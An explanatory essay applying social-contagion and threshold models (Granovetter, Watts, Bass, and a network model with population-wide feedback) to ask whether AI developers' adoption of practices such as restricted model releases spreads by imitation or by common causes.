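# Sudden adoption under population-wide social influence, and whether it describes how AI developers take up capabilities and safety practices

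## What it means for a practice to spread suddenly among AI developers

Social contagion is the spread of a behaviour, a product or an idea from people who have taken it up to people who have not. Sociologists, economists and physicists have built mathematical models of it, and some of those models have an odd property. When people respond to the overall level of adoption as well as to their own contacts, a slightly more attractive product can go from almost no users to a large share of the population, with nothing in between. AI developers, meaning organisations that train general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, sometimes seem to move in this way: several of them take up the same method or safeguard within weeks. Did each adoption cause the next? (Adoption here means a developer's first public use of a method, capability, standard or safety practice.)

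One example is restricted release, the practice of giving a new model only to vetted users. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of major flaws in operating systems, web browsers and other software, and let only selected organisations use it, for defensive work. A week later OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its flagship model tuned for security work, and at first offered it only to vetted firms and researchers, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.4-Cyber After Anthropic Debuts AI Model Mythos*. Google became the third on 30 September, when it withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

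Influence between Anthropic and OpenAI may have run both ways. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* described OpenAI's April move as in effect a direct response to Anthropic's move the same month. But OpenAI was expanding an access programme that it already ran, and news of its security model had leaked earlier that month, according to Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Follows Anthropic in Limiting Access to Its Cyber-Focused Model* (2026). Which company went first depends on how the practice is defined. OpenAI may well have been first to vet the people who get cyber capabilities, while Anthropic was first to keep its strongest model off general sale. By June, Anthropic was working on a formal programme to decide who could use its Mythos models, and OpenAI already had a similar two-tier system, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's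 kingmakers* (2026).

On 26 June, OpenAI and Anthropic announced limited releases within hours of each other, but imitation played little part. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol at the Trump administration's request. The administration had just let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of users, two weeks after the US Commerce Department effectively banned the model. This is an example of a common cause, which is an outside event, law or technical advance that makes many actors adopt a practice at once without any influence between them.

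### How adoption spreads

The share of adopters plotted against time often forms an S, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off. Smartphones might spread this way through a school year group, with a few pupils having one in the autumn, most getting one over the winter, and the last holdouts getting one by summer. Imitation would explain this curve, because it needs both adopters to copy and people who have yet to adopt, and there are plenty of both in the middle. Steadily falling prices would produce the same curve without imitation if each family had a price at which it would buy and most of those prices were close together. *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (Young, 2006) calls this second mechanism a moving equilibrium and compares it with four others: plain delay, hearing from an adopter, conformity, and learning from adopters' results.

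Conformity models give each actor a threshold, the number or share of others who must adopt before that actor does. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gives the example of a boring lecture that people cannot leave because too few others have left. A listener's threshold is higher if they want to be polite and lower if they have somewhere else to be. The threshold is the point where the benefits of leaving begin to exceed the costs, so two people can have the same threshold for different reasons. An AI developer might likewise publish a safety framework (its policy on testing its models for severe risks and responding to what it finds) only after four rivals have published theirs.

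Some things can spread through a single contact. One friend can tell you who won the championship, however many others have not heard. Centola, in *Complex contagions*, calls this simple contagion. In complex contagion, a person needs reinforcement from several adopters before adopting. In March 2013 nearly three million people changed their Facebook profile picture to a red and pink equals sign to support same-sex marriage, and most would do so only after seeing several others do it. Centola gives four reasons why people wait. The new thing may be more useful when others have it, safer to be seen with, or more credible as worth the effort, or it may appeal only to people who have already got each other excited. Friends who hold back also matter in complex contagion, because each is a sign that the behaviour is not yet widely accepted.

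Both kinds probably occur among AI developers. One published paper can be enough to pass on a training trick. Holding back a profitable model looks more like the case of the equals sign, since each rival that keeps selling is a reason not to do it. Centola also argues that well-connected people adopt contentious things late because they see the most non-adopters, so such changes tend to start at the edge of a network. Restricted release seems to go against this, since it started with some of the best-connected developers in the field, but that may only be because few others had a model dangerous enough to restrict.

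How a practice spreads also depends on whose behaviour actors respond to. Local influence comes from adopters with whom an actor has direct ties. Rooftop solar is a well-studied example. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder and colleagues, 2026) cites data from California in which one more installation raised the probability of another by close to a percentage point, and a similar pattern among German households in which imitation faded with distance. Global feedback comes from the overall share of adopters, as when someone buys a book because it tops the bestseller list, without knowing anyone who has read it. *Network localization governs social contagion dynamics with macro-level reinforcement* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attributes such feedback to conformity, to products that work better with more users, and to costs that fall with scale.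 The paper adds this feedback to a model of person-to-person spread and finds that, above a certain strength of feedback called the reinforcement threshold, final adoption jumps as the product becomes more attractive, instead of growing gradually from zero. It calls this a mixed-order transition because the jump keeps some of the statistical features of a gradual one.

### Two meanings of "sudden"

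In ordinary speech, a sudden change is a fast one. Modellers often use the word to mean that a slight improvement in some condition, such as a product's price, its attractiveness, or the cost of running a safety test, leads to a vastly larger outcome. A change can be sudden in either sense without being sudden in the other, and much of the confusion about social tipping comes from mixing the two.

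A practice can spread quickly without a discontinuous jump in adoption. In the standard epidemic model, adopters persuade others for a while and then lose interest. If each early adopter persuades 0.95 others on average, the practice dies out. At 1.05 it ends up with about 9% of a large population, at 1.1 with about 18%, and at 1.2 with about 31%. Final adoption rises steeply from zero but never jumps, so the transition is continuous. These shares don't depend on how fast the practice spreads. If everyone meets, persuades and loses interest ten times as quickly, an average of 1.1 still leads to 18% adoption, but in a tenth of the time. The whole S-curve could take only a week and look nearly vertical on a chart, even though the transition is continuous.

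Granovetter's riot example shows the opposite case, in which a small change in conditions transforms the outcome but the process can be slow. In a crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join. One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, and the riot grows until it includes all 100. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the window still breaks but nobody joins. Raising one person's threshold by 1 therefore cuts the riot from 100 people to one, which is about as close to a discontinuous transition as a crowd of 100 can come. Yet the riot need not grow quickly. If each person took a month to react, it would take more than eight years to reach all 100.

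Granovetter imagines newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals on one afternoon and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens on the other, although the two crowds are almost identical. If three developers restrict their releases within six months, observers could easily misjudge how cautious each one has become in the same way.

The term "critical" can be confusing because, as Krueger and colleagues point out, physicists use it for smooth transitions, while writers on tipping points use "critical transition" for an abrupt jump. Physics has transitions of both sorts. Certain metals gain their magnetism gradually, from zero, as they cool below a critical temperature, while the density of water changes all at once when it boils.

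"Tipping point" is an even looser term. *What Do You Mean, 'Tipping Point'?* (van Nes, Arani and colleagues, 2016) traces the phrase to studies of white residents leaving US city neighbourhoods in the 1950s, and finds that its use in science rose sharply after Malcolm Gladwell's popular book of 2000. The paper recommends keeping the term broad, to cover any case in which self-reinforcing change accelerates and carries a system to a new state. That definition is too broad for the question about AI developers, because it would include a smartphone craze that spread by imitation along an ordinary S-curve.

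Their distinction between two ways of tipping is more useful. Conditions can change until the old state is no longer stable, as when nutrients built up in a clear Dutch lake until it turned murky in the late 1960s. Or a shock can change the system directly, enough to tip it, as when a fire or a severe winter kills much of a population. Among AI developers, cheaper safety testing would be a change in conditions, while one large developer suddenly adopting a practice would be a shock.

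A jump in this sense is hard to detect in any single history. The equals sign spread across Facebook within a week, but whether that fast spread was also discontinuous depends on what would have happened to a slightly less appealing campaign, which nobody ran. The same difficulty applies to AI development, because its history has also run only once.

### The developers

There are roughly a dozen to twenty frontier developers, depending on how they are counted. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve with a published safety framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Sixteen companies had agreed to publish one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined them later. Of the eight companies that made this commitment but are not on METR's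 list, six had published no framework when METR compiled its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published documents of a different kind. DeepSeek is not one of the twenty, so counting only companies that made the commitment leaves out at least one clearly important developer.

AI developers vary greatly in size. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among the largest companies in the world, while Magic is a start-up that works on coding models. When Google adopts a practice, the practice reaches more users than when Magic does, and rivals are more likely to notice.

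AI developers are connected in many ways. Staff move from one to another (former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic), and researchers read each other's papers. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent computing power to developers they compete with, and Nvidia sells chips to most developers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members of the industry body, which admits firms that can show both frontier capability and a commitment to safety. The forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 and gave an update in February 2026 on its members' exchange of information about threats and vulnerabilities.

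Three of the six went further in 2026. In September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They plan to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and model it on FINRA, the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

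In a group this small, every developer can watch every other, so local influence and global feedback are hard to tell apart. Developers also compete with the firms they learn from, so a developer slowed down by a safeguard will lose customers to the firm it learned the safeguard from.

### Three tests

Whether threshold models describe these developers comes down to three questions.

1. Does adoption by other developers raise a developer's chance of adopting?
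2. Is that effect strong enough to produce a jump?
3. Can anyone tell the effect apart from common causes?

Adoption by some developers could easily make others less likely to adopt a practice. If its rivals hold their best models back, a developer that releases its own may gain their customers. Announcement dates are weak evidence of influence in either direction. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Someone who saw only the public statements might have concluded that Amodei's call persuaded the other two companies.

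Real influence is not enough to produce a jump. In Granovetter's second crowd, every one of the 99 bystanders would riot if enough others did, but none does. Xue and colleagues find something similar in their network model, where global feedback produces a jump only if a substantial fraction of the population also has similar chances of adopting, so that many adopt at nearly the same time. Developers as different as Google and Magic seem unlikely to meet that condition. However, the model concerns much larger networks, and Krueger and colleagues warn against applying a result from one system to another without checking that its assumptions hold there.

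Common causes are probably the hardest thing to rule out. The June releases had a visible one, the government's vetting. A less visible one may lie behind the whole sequence. If several developers' models became good at finding software flaws at about the same time, each developer would have had reason to restrict access even if it had never heard of the others. Young is fairly hopeful that the shape of the adoption curve can be used to distinguish between mechanisms. When people merely delay, for instance, the share of adopters after time *t* is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the rate at which they get round to it. That curve is steepest at the start and never forms an S. But news that reaches everyone from an outside source gives the same formula, and Young's method assumes a large population and plenty of data, while a dozen adoption dates are too few to trace a curve. Better evidence would come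 from a developer unaffected by the common causes, with no dangerous model and no request from a government, that still restricted access after its rivals did.

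## Threshold models in which everyone sees the overall level of adoption

Granovetter's riot model comes down to one equation. Let *x* be the share of a group that has adopted something, and let *F*(*x*) be the share of the group with thresholds of *x* or lower. If 60% of a crowd is rioting now, the people rioting one round later will be exactly those with thresholds of 60% or less. In general,

*x*(*t*+1) = *F*(*x*(*t*)).

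Adoption stops changing when *F*(*x*) = *x*, which Granovetter calls an equilibrium.

The crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 has only one equilibrium, 100 rioters. The altered crowd, which has nobody with threshold 1 and two people with threshold 2, has a second equilibrium at 1, because a lone rioter brings out nobody new. If a single bystander joined by mistake, two rioters would meet the thresholds of three people, and the riot would grow to 100.

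Even the original crowd's makeup is partly a matter of chance. Granovetter imagines a city whose residents have thresholds spread evenly from 0% to 99%, and crowds of 100 that gather there at random. About 37% of those crowds contain nobody with a threshold of 0, so no riot starts. In another 14%, one person riots and nobody joins. The city could therefore have no riot one day and a full riot the next, even if its residents stayed the same.

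Everyone in this model responds to the same number, *x*, so it contains global feedback and no local influence. Michard and Bouchaud, in *Theory of collective opinion shifts*, consider this realistic where the total is public, as with an opinion poll. Adoption that nobody sees has no effect. Granovetter mentions villagers who take up family planning but hide it, so adoption has passed many of their neighbours' thresholds without the neighbours knowing. Similarly, a developer that quietly tightens its safeguards does not influence other developers.

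The model also assumes that additional adopters never discourage anyone from adopting. Granovetter gives the exception of an unfamiliar restaurant on a Saturday evening, where diners may be wary of an empty room but also avoid a packed one because of the wait. Similarly, a developer might restrict its models along with the first few rivals, then release them once most rivals have stopped selling theirs. If some actors behave this way, adoption may rise and fall without ever settling.

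### When a jump appears

So far nothing but other people's behaviour affects anyone. To add prices, laws and everything else, suppose that an actor adopts if

*h* + *Jx* ≥ its threshold,

where *h* is the outside incentive and *J* is the strength of global feedback, meaning how much incentive would be added if everyone else adopted. For a safety practice, cheaper testing or a government request would raise *h*. Thresholds are now amounts of incentive, but with *h* = 0 and *J* = 1 they are the same shares as before. The equilibria are the solutions of *x* = *F*(*h* + *Jx*).

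Imagine that one more percent of the group adopts. Everyone's incentive rises by *J*/100, and this tips the people whose thresholds lie just above the old level. If they make up less than one percent of the group, they tip fewer people still, and the chain dies out. If they make up more than one percent, the chain grows until it runs out of people with thresholds in that range. A jump therefore needs *J* times the density of thresholds to exceed 1 somewhere. When thresholds follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation *s*, the density is highest at the mean, where it equals 1/(*s*√(2π)). The condition for a jump is

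*J*/(*s*√(2π)) > 1.

In other words, *J* has to be more than about 2.5 times *s*. The average threshold affects how much outside incentive is needed to set off a jump, but not whether one is possible.

In this example, *J* = 1 and the average threshold is 1. The left-hand side is 1.33 when *s* = 0.3, so adoption can jump, but 0.80 when *s* = 0.5, so it can't. The table gives the share of adopters at different levels of outside incentive, for a group that starts with almost no adopters and one that starts with almost everyone having adopted.

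| Outside incentive *h* | *s* = 0.3, *h* rising | *s* = 0.3, *h* falling | *s* = 0.5, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 3% | 3% | 23% |
| 0.45 | 5% | 5% | 33% |
| 0.46 | 5% | 85% | 36% |
| 0.50 | 8% | 92% | 50% |
| 0.54 | 15% | 95% | 64% |
| 0.55 | 95% | 95% | 67% |
| 0.60 | 97% | 97% | 77% |

In the more uniform group, adoption rises slowly to 23% as *h* increases, then jumps to 95% when *h* passes 0.548. If *h* then decreases, adoption stays high until *h* reaches 0.452, where it drops from 77% to 5%. This dependence on the direction of change is called hysteresis. Between those two values of *h*, a temporary shock can trigger the jump without a better incentive. At *h* = 0.50, a group stuck at 8% adoption will rise to 92% if something temporarily pushes adoption past 50%.

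At *h* = 0.55, just past the value at which the jump occurs, adoption grows by less than 0.2 percentage points a round as it passes 23%, and it takes dozens of rounds to get through this slow stretch.

Adoption in the more varied group never jumps, despite the same feedback. One extra percentage point of adopters brings in at most another 0.8 points, which bring in at most another 0.64, and so on, for a total of at most five points. Imitation can therefore make this group up to five times as responsive to outside incentives, and its adoption curve may look steep. But a small improvement in incentives leads to only a limited rise in adoption.

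Krueger and colleagues compare Granovetter's model to a bundle of fibres under a growing load. When one fibre snaps, the rest carry its share. If all the fibres are about equally strong, the first few breaks can bring down the whole bundle. If their strengths vary widely, the strong ones take up the load and the damage builds gradually.

More variety in thresholds can also cause a jump. Granovetter gives 100 people normally distributed thresholds with an average of 25 and gradually widens the spread. Until the standard deviation reaches about 12.2, no more than about six people riot. Just past that point, almost everyone does. Granovetter saw no obvious sociological reason for the sudden change, but it makes sense that a wider spread would lead more people to riot. When thresholds are bunched around 25, hardly anyone is willing to start. With a wider spread, a few people are, and the rest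 are still similar enough to follow. As a share of the crowd, 12.2 people is *s* = 0.122, which puts *J*/(*s*√(2π)) at 3.3, far above 1. If *s* grew past 0.4, plenty of people would be willing to start, but there would be no jump.

A practice among AI developers would therefore spread suddenly only if a few of them were willing to go first and most of the others had similar thresholds. That seems more likely for a practice that takes every developer little effort, such as publishing a document, than for one that would occupy a few engineers at some developers but force others to give up their best-selling product. Nobody has measured *J* or *s* for any of these practices, so this is a guess about which cases to look at first.

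### Magnets and hysteresis

Michard and Bouchaud base their version of the model on the random-field Ising model from the physics of magnets. Each atom in a piece of iron acts as a tiny magnet that can point up or down. An external field pushes all the atoms one way, each atom tends to line up with the others, and impurities give each one a bias of its own. In Michard and Bouchaud's version, people decide whether to buy something. Public information such as a price takes the place of the external field, imitation replaces alignment, and personal taste replaces the impurities. The critical strength of imitation is proportional to the spread of tastes, as in the condition above. Beyond it, opinion can swing abruptly even though the outside pressure changes gradually.

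The word "hysteresis" also comes from magnetised iron. Below a certain temperature, the field needed to flip a magnet one way differs from the field at which it flips back, which is how magnets store information. Similarly, if the US government stopped asking for restricted releases, developers might continue them because their rivals were still doing so. But a developer might also keep a system for vetting customers simply because it has already paid for it, so persistence is only weak evidence of feedback among developers.

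The economists Brock and Durlauf (1995) reach a similar result in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, which models people who choose between two options and care about the average choice. Once social interactions exceed a particular strength, more than one average can sustain itself. Two groups with the same incentives can then settle at very different averages, which Brock and Durlauf offer as an explanation for large differences in behaviour between groups. The economist Thomas Schelling had already found multiple equilibria at about the same time as Granovetter's work. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, he applied the idea to faculty seminars, pick-up volleyball and jaywalking.

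Michard and Bouchaud also derive a pattern that could reveal imitation to an outside observer. When external conditions change steadily, the speed of adoption plotted over time forms a peak. Without imitation, a population that makes the change in half the time has a peak half as wide and twice as high. Close to the critical strength of imitation, the height is proportional to the width to the power −2/3, so a peak half as wide is only about 59% higher. The test requires many separate populations undergoing the same change, such as the countries of Europe. Frontier AI developers are one population, so the test would be hard to apply to them.

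### What networks add

Most people pay more attention to some adopters than to others. In Granovetter's example, 48 people in a crowd of 100 are rioting, so someone with a threshold of 50% should stay out. But if friends count double and 15 of that person's 20 friends have joined, the riot counts as 63 people out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. In simulations, friendships like these usually prevented the riot of 100, and most often only one person rioted. The crowd with the altered threshold was much less affected, and its riots rarely grew beyond five or ten people.

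*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) removes global feedback. Each person sees only their own contacts and adopts once a certain share of them have. If that share is 18% for everyone, one adopter is enough to tip a person with five contacts (20%) but not a person with six (17%). One adopter can set off a cascade through a large network only if the easily tipped people are connected to one another across it. This fails when people have too few contacts, because the network is fragmented, and when they have too many, because hardly anyone responds to a single adopter. In Watts's simulations with 10,000 people, large cascades happened only when the average number of contacts was between about one and six.

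At the lower end of that range, the size of the largest cascades grows gradually from zero. Towards the upper end, cascades become larger and rarer until they vanish, which makes the transition there discontinuous. In one set of 1,000 trials near the upper end, 999 died out and one spread across the network, although nothing about its starting point distinguished it in advance. So global feedback isn't necessary for a jump. Watts also finds that more varied thresholds make large cascades possible in more networks because, much as in Granovetter's example, people with low thresholds start them. More variation in the number of contacts has the opposite effect, since the people whom one adopter can tip then tend to have few contacts to pass the behaviour on to.

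Ties between distant parts of a network speed up the spread of news and disease, but *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) shows that these ties can stop a complex contagion, which is a behaviour people adopt only after more than one of their contacts has. Centola and Macy model 40,000 people on a grid where each has eight neighbours, then replace some of the local ties with random ones. A rumour can reach a new neighbourhood through one tie, but a complex contagion needs several overlapping ties, called a wide bridge, and random rewiring destroys these bridges faster than it builds new ones. When people need two adopters among their eight neighbours, the behaviour reaches almost everyone until about 10% of ties are random, and beyond that it reaches less than 1% of people. When they need three, the limit is about 3% of ties. A moderate amount of rewiring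 can still help the behaviour spread if people don't need many adopters, because a few wide bridges form by chance.

A researcher who changes jobs can carry a training trick from one AI developer to another. The same researcher would probably have more trouble persuading the new employer to delay a product, because that may take pressure from colleagues, customers and several rivals at once. But if every developer can see what all the others do, wide bridges (multiple ties between groups) matter less, and Granovetter's original threshold model is probably the better starting point.

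In *From continuous to discontinuous transitions in social diffusion*, Tuzón, Fernández-Gracia and Eguíluz (2018) present a model in which sudden adoption depends largely on how much more persuasive two adopters are than one. People adopt with a probability that depends on how many adopters they meet, and adopters give up at a constant rate. If each person meets ten others, final adoption jumps when two adopters are more than about 2.2 times as persuasive as one. Otherwise it grows smoothly from zero, including when two adopters are exactly twice as persuasive as one.

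### Feedback without a jump

The best-known model of how new products spread has global feedback and never jumps. Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, assumes that the timing of a first purchase depends on how many people have already bought. In the notation of *The Bass Model*, a guide for marketers, people who have yet to buy do so at a rate of

*p* + *qx*,

where *x* is the share of eventual buyers who already have the product, *p* is the influence of outside sources such as advertising, and *q* is the strength of imitation. Bass tested the model on eleven consumer durables and got good predictions of the size and timing of peak sales. The pattern has since recurred for many products and services in many countries, according to *Diffusion of New Products*.

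With *p* at 0.02 a year and *q* at 0.4, adoption takes about 9.6 years to go from 10% to 90%. Doubling *q*, the strength of imitation, cuts this to about 5.1 years. The S-curve gets steeper, but everyone in the market eventually buys in both cases. Imitation affects only when people buy in this model, so changing its strength cannot make final adoption jump. In a threshold model, by contrast, an actor whose threshold is never reached never adopts.

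Letting people give the product up again doesn't produce a jump either. If *p* is zero and adopters quit at a rate *m*, adoption settles at 1 − *m*/*q* whenever *q* is larger than *m*. This level is about 9% when *q* is 10% above *m*, and it rises smoothly as *q* increases. A jump becomes possible if the rate of adoption is *qx*² instead of *qx*, as if each person had to meet two adopters. The product then always dies out when *q* is below 4*m*, but at *q* = 4*m* adoption can stay at half the population, provided that at least half have the product to begin with. The jump is possible because adopters reinforce one another, so each new adopter adds more persuasion than the last instead of the same amount.

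A fast S-curve among AI developers would therefore fit both Bass's model and Granovetter's. A common cause could also produce one. In an example Granovetter borrows from the sociologist Max Weber, people on a street put up their umbrellas at the same moment because it has started to rain. The threshold model represents the rain as a rise in *h*. Granovetter considers the model in effect falsified if nearly everyone's threshold is 0% or 100%, meaning that people open their umbrellas or keep them closed whatever others do.

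Checking this requires measuring thresholds. Granovetter suggests inferring them from the order in which people adopt, then looking for characteristics that predict them. David Dozier tried this with family planning in 23 Korean villages, using 18 of them to predict what happened in the other five. The model did far better than standard methods when the characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse when they explained less than half. Granovetter urges caution about the better results, because nobody could have measured some of those characteristics before the period the data cover.

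The order of adoption can also mislead. A developer that is fourth to restrict a model may have been waiting for three others to do so, or it may just have finished its model last.

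## The network model with population-wide influence and its tricritical point

People in Granovetter's crowd respond only to the total number of rioters, while people in Watts's network respond only to their own contacts. Xue and colleagues combine both kinds of influence in a model published in 2023 and revised in December 2025. In their model, a product passes from person to person, and everyone becomes easier to persuade as it spreads through the population.

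### How the model works

Each person is in one of three states. People in state S (susceptible) have not adopted the product. People in state A have just adopted it and promote it to their contacts. People in state R still have it but no longer promote it. R stands for "recovered" because the model comes from the study of epidemics. At the start, one randomly chosen person is in state A and everyone else is in state S.

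In each round, everyone in state A makes one attempt to persuade each contact in state S. An attempt succeeds with probability

min(1, β + α*R*/*N*),

where β is the product's own attractiveness, α is the strength of global feedback, *R* is the number of people in state R after the previous round, and *N* is the size of the population. The "min" only keeps the probability from going above 1. After a round of promotion, people in state A move to state R. The process ends when nobody is left in state A, and final adoption is the share of the population in state R.

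Suppose that everyone has ten contacts, β is 0.1 and α is 0.2. The first adopter persuades one person on average. Once 30% of the population is in state R, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.16. About three of an adopter's ten contacts already have the product, so the adopter persuades 7 × 0.16 = 1.12 people on average. Without feedback, the adopter would persuade only 7 × 0.1 = 0.7 people on average, and the spread would be dying out.

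For AI developers, β could be how convincing one developer's results with a new training method are to another, and α how much more convincing those results become once the whole field uses the method. The single round of promotion seems to suit a craze better than a safety framework, which can stay on a developer's website for years.

Nobody in this model has a threshold. One contact with an adopter can be enough for someone to adopt at any time, so this is simple contagion, with the chance that a contact leads to adoption rising with the total number of adopters. As in Granovetter's model, everyone responds to the same total, and early adopters make later adoption more likely.

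### Where the jump begins

Xue and colleagues solve the model with dynamic message passing, a method that tracks the probability of persuasion along every tie in a network. A rougher calculation, which is not in their paper, is enough to find where a jump begins. It assumes a large population in which each adopter approaches *k* random people and the probability of success stays below 1.

When a share *r* of the population has adopted, an attempt to persuade someone who hasn't succeeds with probability β + α*r*. A share 1 − *r* of people haven't, so each adopter brings in an average of

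*k*(β + α*r*)(1 − *r*)

others. At the very start *r* is practically zero, and this is just *k*β. A single adopter can therefore start a large contagion only if *k*β is above 1, however strong the feedback is, because there is no adoption yet for it to amplify. Xue, Cui and Di (2023), in *Identifying the structure patterns to govern the performance of localization*, make the same argument for networks.

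Now suppose that *k*β is exactly 1 and that 1% of the population has adopted. There are 1% fewer people left to persuade, but the chance of persuading each of them has risen by *k*α percent. If *k*α is below 1, adopters become less effective at persuading others as the product spreads, and the contagion dies out. If *k*α is above 1, they become more effective and the contagion accelerates.

Where does it stop? While the share of adopters grows by a small amount d*r*, each person receives an average of *k*(β + α*r*)d*r* pitches that would persuade them. Over the whole contagion this adds up to *k*β*r* + *k*α*r*²/2, where *r* is now the final share. If these pitches arrive at random, the chance of receiving none is *e* to the power of minus that sum. The people who receive none are the 1 − *r* who never adopt, so

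−ln(1 − *r*) = *k*β*r* + *k*α*r*²/2.

One solution is always *r* = 0. To find the others near zero, replace the left-hand side with *r* + *r*²/2 + *r*³/3, which is close to it when *r* is small, and divide by *r*:

*k*β − 1 ≈ (1 − *k*α)*r*/2 + *r*²/3.

If *k*α is below 1, final adoption just above *k*β = 1 is about 2(*k*β − 1)/(1 − *k*α), so it grows from zero. If *k*α is slightly above 1, a second solution already exists at *k*β = 1, at about *r* = 3(*k*α − 1)/2, and a contagion that takes off will grow until it reaches that level. The critical point, where large contagions become possible, is therefore *k*β = 1. The tricritical point, where the transition changes from continuous to discontinuous, is *k*α = 1.

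The table gives solutions of the full equation, which are the final shares of adopters for contagions that take off.

| *k*β | *k*α = 0 | *k*α = 0.5 | *k*α = 1 | *k*α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.01 | 2% | 4% | 16% | 69% |
| 1.05 | 9% | 16% | 33% | 72% |
| 1.10 | 18% | 27% | 44% | 75% |
| 1.20 | 31% | 43% | 57% | 80% |

When *k*α is 2, final adoption jumps from 0% to about 68% at *k*β = 1. When *k*α is 0.5, feedback makes a good product more popular (27% instead of 18% at *k*β = 1.1), but adoption doesn't jump. The calculation treats adoption as a continuous flow. In the model, feedback arrives one round late, which lowers the 68% to about 67% but doesn't move the critical or tricritical point.

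Most contagions that start with one adopter don't take off, because the first few people may fail to persuade anyone. The probability of taking off follows the same equation as final adoption without feedback, so the *k*α = 0 column also gives this probability. At *k*β = 1.01, only about 2% of first adopters set off a large contagion. With *k*α at 2, those contagions reach 69% of the population, and the other 98% reach almost nobody. The average over all attempts is about 1.4% and rises smoothly from zero as *k*β increases, so it doesn't show the jump in how far successful contagions spread.

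### Thresholds by another name

The equation for final adoption can also be written as

*r* = 1 − e^(−*P*), with *P* = *k*β*r* + *k*α*r*²/2.

This has the same form as Granovetter's *x* = *F*(*x*). The epidemic model therefore gives the same final adoption as a threshold model in which each person adopts once the total amount of persuasion, *P*, reaches a personal threshold, and the thresholds follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1. But chance determines these thresholds. Someone who adopts late happened to resist several pitches, and if the process were repeated, the late adopter would be someone else. Granovetter's method of inferring thresholds from the order of adoption would still give each person a number, but those numbers would be no use for predicting adoption of the next product.

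*Competing contagion processes* (Min and San Miguel, 2017) combines the two kinds of model. An adopter's attempt to influence a contact succeeds with some probability, and each person adopts after a certain number of successful attempts. If everyone needs only one, this is the ordinary epidemic model. If attempts always succeed and everyone needs a fixed share of their contacts to have adopted, it is Watts's model.

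Min and San Miguel study random networks in which some people adopt after one success and the rest after two. Final adoption grows continuously from zero if fewer than half of the people need two, and jumps if more than half do. The tricritical point occurs when exactly half need two, at a success probability of 0.2 if people have ten contacts on average. This model has no global feedback, so the jump comes entirely from the need for a second success.

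If the more reluctant people need three or more successes, there can be two transitions. Suppose everyone has about ten contacts, 20% of people need one success, and 80% need four. The eager 20% start to adopt once attempts succeed half of the time, and their numbers grow gradually. The others hold out until attempts succeed about 72% of the time, then most of them adopt in a jump. A practice might likewise spread slowly among a few safety-minded AI developers, but that would be poor evidence that the rest will also adopt it slowly.

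### Unequal networks

The calculation above gives everyone the same number of contacts. In most real networks, a few members have far more contacts than the rest. Xue and colleagues ran their model on 74 real networks. Most of these connect scientists who have published together, people who email each other, or members of social media sites. The others include power grids and a map of interacting proteins.

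On a network, the critical value of β is predicted to be close to 1/ρ(*B*), where ρ(*B*) is the largest eigenvalue of the non-backtracking matrix *B*. This matrix records which ties a product can travel along one after another without going straight back to the person it just came from, and ρ(*B*) is the factor by which the number of such routes grows with each extra step. If everyone has *k* contacts, ρ(*B*) is *k* − 1, since one of the contacts is the person who passed the product on. In the first version of the paper, *Network localization strength regulates innovation diffusion with macro-level social influence* (2023), the simulated critical point matches the prediction for about half of the 74 networks. For the others, the prediction can be far too low. In one power grid, it is 0.16, while the simulations give 0.36.

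The tricritical point depends on localization, the degree to which spreading is concentrated on a few central members. Xue and colleagues measure this with a number they call *L*. They first give each member a centrality score, which is high for members with many ties to others who also have many ties, again leaving out routes that double back. *L* is the standard deviation of these scores divided by their mean, and divided again by the average number of contacts. For 49 artificial networks, the best fit to the simulations was

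α_c = 2.63*L*,

where α_c is the value of α at the tricritical point.

The fit ranks the real networks well, though individual predictions vary in quality. For Advogato, an online community of about 5,000 people, the predicted α_c is 0.29 and the simulated one 0.28. For a network of company pages on Facebook, they are 4.35 and 0.87. (The predictions listed in the 2023 version are actually about 2.53 times *L*, but the difference is too small to matter for these comparisons.)

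Many of these values imply extremely strong feedback. If α is above 1, attempts become certain to succeed at some point before the whole population has adopted, even if the product has no attraction of its own. The simulated α_c is above 1 in 43 of the 74 networks. In a network of co-authors from the computer science database DBLP it is 17, so an attempt can't fail once 6% of the population has the product. It is hard to think of a real product with that much feedback. So in more than half of these networks, the model probably predicts gradual adoption for anything people might actually adopt.

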